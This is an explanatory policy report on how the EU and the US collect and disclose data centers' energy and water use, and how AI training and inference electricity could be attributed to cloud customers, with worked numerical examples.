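The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Averages by type or size of data center appear only if the group includes at least three sites. The top size class starts at 10 MW, enough for about 7,000 H100s, so a site with that many falls in the same class as one with 38,000.

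*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the published total for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as Croatia uses. The 106-GWh training run in the earlier example would be about 0.5% of that. The true total must be higher, because many operators don't report. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) puts the number of reporting data centers at about 770, or 36% of those that should report. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. These figures seem to come from the first reporting round in 2024, so coverage may have improved since. If so, part of the 26% growth in electricity use that Stanciuc reports could reflect more sites reporting.

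The sites that reported had an average renewable energy share of 87%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That share is market-based because it includes guarantees of origin, which are certificates that a company can buy separately from its electricity. The power plants supplying these sites may therefore be much less clean.

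### Why the figures for single sites are secret

The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centers, except trade secrets and other confidential material. The 2024 regulation classifies everything an individual site reports to the database as commercially sensitive. Schmidt and Joyner traced this clause to comments sent in early 2024 by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both proposed the same new article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. An EU official replied that the Commission had considered all the comments it received, and the Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

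According to people close to the matter, the Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. They might, but nearly two-thirds of eligible sites had failed to report even when promised secrecy. Publication is also workable, since Microsoft's *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* gives data on the company's Italian data centers, as Italian rules require.

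Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters requested the data in all 27 member states, and in September the newsroom filed a complaint under the convention. The committee that oversees the treaty was due to decide in November whether to accept the case. Without the data, outsiders have to make their own estimates, as Schmidt and Joyner did in *Revealed* (2026) for thousands of European data center projects.

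### A label that grades efficiency

The Commission plans to publish some information about individual sites through a new label. It proposed the rules in September 2026, and Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It is unclear whether the rules have entered into force. The law firm Linklaters expects the first labels by August 15, 2027, according to its summary of the July draft, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

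Each data center would receive one grade from A to G for energy and another for water. The energy grade depends on PUE, the measure of a building's overhead. An A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a site above 1.90 gets a G. For water, an A requires at most 0.1 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, and anything above 1 liter gets a G. A data center that matched Google's averages, a PUE of 1.09 and 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and a G for water.

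These grades don't depend on how much energy a site uses. At a PUE of 1.1, a site whose computers draw 1 MW all year uses about 10 GWh, and one whose computers draw 100 MW uses about 960 GWh. Both would get an A. Stanciuc reports that the Aarhus complaint argues that choosing ratios over actual consumption "favors the industry over public interest". Ratios are useful for comparing the design of two buildings, but they can't be added up to give a national total for energy use.

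PUE also doesn't measure how much work the chips do with their electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticized an earlier draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. Moving the run of 10^26 operations from H100s to GB200s would halve its electricity use, but the energy grade wouldn't change if the buildings had the same overhead. The Commission must review the rules by the end of 2028, and according to Linklaters it will consider adding indicators for computing equipment and audits of the reported data.

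So far, EU rules require data centers to report their efficiency but not to reach any particular level. The European Commission is consulting on minimum standards until December 14, 2026, and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Other commitments may stay optional, according to a leaked draft of EU plans to expand data centers described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

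### The AI Act's energy figure

The AI Act's energy rules apply to models instead of buildings. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but don't have to publish it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones.

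A developer that doesn't know how much energy a model consumed can estimate it from the computing resources used, but the result depends on the assumptions it chooses. For the 10^26 run, the estimate is 139 GWh at full power and 106 GWh at typical power. An authority that knew only the number of operations would have an even wider range of estimates, because it wouldn't know which chips the developer had used.

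The AI Act doesn't specify whether a model's energy consumption includes the energy used to answer users. On the standard form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, providers report electricity use only for training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only how many operations the model needs for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. To convert that into electricity use, an authority would have to find out how many tokens the service generates and on what hardware.

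The form's training figure could also leave out experiments and abandoned models. Final training runs account for about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, according to the earlier estimate. If electricity use followed the same proportions, a company that documented 106 GWh for its final runs would have used about 2,100 GWh in total.

Developers who rent their chips have another difficulty, because the cloud provider measures the energy use. If the provider withholds the information needed for an estimate, the form lets the developer omit the energy figure and say what information is missing.

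### Patchier rules in the United States

The United States has no long-running federal survey of data centers' electricity use, so Berkeley Lab has to estimate the national total. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which compiles US energy statistics, tried to survey cryptocurrency miners by ordering them to report their electricity use every month. Miners sued in Texas, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the responses. The agency had used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment period, so the episode doesn't show that a survey of AI data centers would fail in court.

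State laws mostly deal with the power grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new sites that request at least 75 MW to disclose their backup generators and any similar requests for power elsewhere in the state, and it lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example need about 64 MW at full power, including cooling, so a site built only for that run could fall below the threshold. Oregon's POWER Act, also from 2025, puts data centers above 20 MW (about 12,000 H100s) in a separate class of electricity customers so that other customers don't pay for the grid upgrades data centers need.

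These thresholds suit the grid because a power line has to carry the same load whatever the chips are computing. But a connection request gives a site's maximum power, not how much electricity it will use. A site that requests 100 MW could use up to 876 GWh a year.

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It covers whole companies, so a large cloud provider's figure combines AI with everything else it does. When a developer rents chips, the emissions from their electricity normally count as purchased-energy emissions for the provider and as supply-chain emissions for the developer. The requirement to report supply-chain emissions starts later. California's legislature also passed a bill in 2025 that would have made data centers report their water use, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

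### One training run and one chatbot

Suppose a data center in Sweden has two customers. A laboratory uses 106 GWh from January to March to train a frontier model, and a chatbot company uses 88 GWh over the year to answer a billion short prompts a day. The table shows where each would appear.

| Record | Training run | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU data center database | Part of the site's 194 GWh | Part of the site's 194 GWh |
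| Published EU statistics | Part of Sweden's total | Part of Sweden's total |
| EU label from 2027 | Affects the site's ratios only | Affects the site's ratios only |
| AI Act documentation | About 106 GWh, perhaps estimated | Operations for one test task |

The Swedish authorities would know the site's total but not each customer's share. If the total rose to 300 GWh the following year, they couldn't tell whether the laboratory had trained a second model or the chatbot had more than doubled its traffic. With only two customers, they could subtract the laboratory's 106 GWh from the total, but a real cloud data center may have hundreds. A run that started in December would also span two reporting years, with about 37 GWh in the first and 69 GWh in the second.

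The AI Act's record for the chatbot would be the same however many prompts it answered each day. This omission is the larger gap, because inference probably uses more of the industry's electricity than training does.

### What cloud providers already tell their customers

A cloud provider could divide a site's electricity among its customers using the chip-hours on their bills and the measured power of the servers. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 already requires data centers that serve other companies to tell each customer every year how much energy that customer directly accounted for. The figure doesn't go to a regulator, but a customer that develops AI could use it in its AI Act documentation.

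Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer their cloud customers carbon reports, which break down emissions by service, region and time. These reports help companies with their climate accounts, but they don't separate training from inference. They have generally given emissions instead of kilowatt-hours, which makes it hard to work out how much electricity a customer used.

The accounting method also makes it harder to estimate energy use from reported emissions. Amazon's tool at first gave only market-based figures and added location-based ones later. At Google's rates, the market-based figure for the 106-GWh run is about 10,000 tonnes. Someone who divided that by the grid's average emission rate would conclude that the run had used only 29 GWh. Reporting in kilowatt-hours would avoid this error and let a regulator apply the same emission rates to every provider.

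### How to divide shared electricity

Customers share cooling, networks and spare machines, so the provider has to decide how much of each to assign to each customer. Suppose a data center has 50,000 H100s. One customer trains models on 30,000 of them, another runs inference on 15,000, and 5,000 sit idle in reserve. Including its share of server and network power, each training chip draws 1.05 kW, each inference chip half as much, and each idle chip 0.28 kW. Cooling and other overhead add 20%, bringing the site's total to about 49 MW.

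| Method | Training customer | Inference customer |
|---|---|---|
| By chip-hours | 32.6 MW | 16.3 MW |
| By measured power | 39.1 MW | 9.8 MW |

Dividing the electricity by chip-hours puts the inference customer's yearly use at 143 GWh, while dividing it by measured power puts it at 86 GWh for the same chips. Measured power is fairer here because training chips work harder and need more cooling, but chip-hours are easier to check because every provider bills for them. Electricity for reserve machines is harder to assign. If the provider keeps them mainly for surges in chatbot use, most of their electricity should arguably count toward the inference customer's total.

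A regulator could allow either method as long as the provider named it and the customers' figures added up to the reading on the site's meter. Requiring the figures to match the meter would prevent providers from leaving out idle machines or cooling, and the total would be right even if the division among customers was debatable. To compare customers of different providers, however, the regulator would have to prescribe one method.

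The case for confidentiality is stronger for a customer's energy figures than for a site's. A competitor who learned that a laboratory had used 106 GWh on H100s in three months could estimate that it had trained a model using about 10^26 operations. A yearly figure for a large site with many customers reveals much less. The regulator could therefore collect customers' figures in confidence and publish only the totals, while still publishing each site's electricity and water use.

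### Separate labels or one energy threshold?

Labeling training and inference separately would help forecasters, because the two are growing at different rates, and would help governments decide where to encourage new data centers. Training can happen far from users, so a region with spare clean power might want to attract it. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a US bill introduced in 2024, would have set up a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental effects, but Congress didn't pass it.

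Labels can be less accurate for statistics than for finding frontier training. Suppose the provider of the Swedish data center labelled the work with the classifier Rahman and Tajdari tested, and its error rates applied equally to electricity. The classifier would wrongly count about 2.7 GWh of inference as training and 1.2 GWh of training as inference, so the training figure would be 107.5 GWh instead of 106. A false-positive rate of about 3% barely affects a total, but in a search for a handful of frontier runs it would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

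Deciding what the labels mean is harder. Reinforcement learning consists partly of inference, and developers also use inference to generate synthetic data for training. Two companies could label the same work differently, and a company under pressure over its training emissions might prefer to call more of its work inference. A third category for mixed work would help, but it could become the largest of the three at a frontier developer.

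A simple energy threshold avoids these questions. A law could require providers to report every customer that used more than, say, 10 GWh in a year, whatever the purpose. Roughly 900 busy H100s use that much electricity in a year. The laboratory and the chatbot company would both far exceed the threshold. The retailer with 2,000 H100s would use about 11 to 23 GWh, depending on how busy its chips were, so the provider would report it too. The start-up would use less than 1 GWh even if it kept its 64 chips busy all year.

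The start-up's electricity would still count toward the site's total, so the threshold can leave out small customers without distorting the result. A company that uses 9 GWh at each of three providers would not be reported by name either, but each site's meter would include its electricity. The threshold would also have to apply to a provider's own AI division, or the electricity that Google and Meta use for their models would appear only in the site totals.

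A government couldn't work out how much electricity goes to AI from an energy threshold alone, since a customer above 10 GWh could be running a bank's databases. Recording the type of chip would solve most of this problem, because few customers rent accelerators for anything but AI, scientific computing or graphics. Providers already have that information on their bills, so it would be easier to add first than labels for training and inference. Regulators could then ask only the largest accelerator users to estimate how their electricity divides between training and inference, and check those estimates against readings at a sample of sites.
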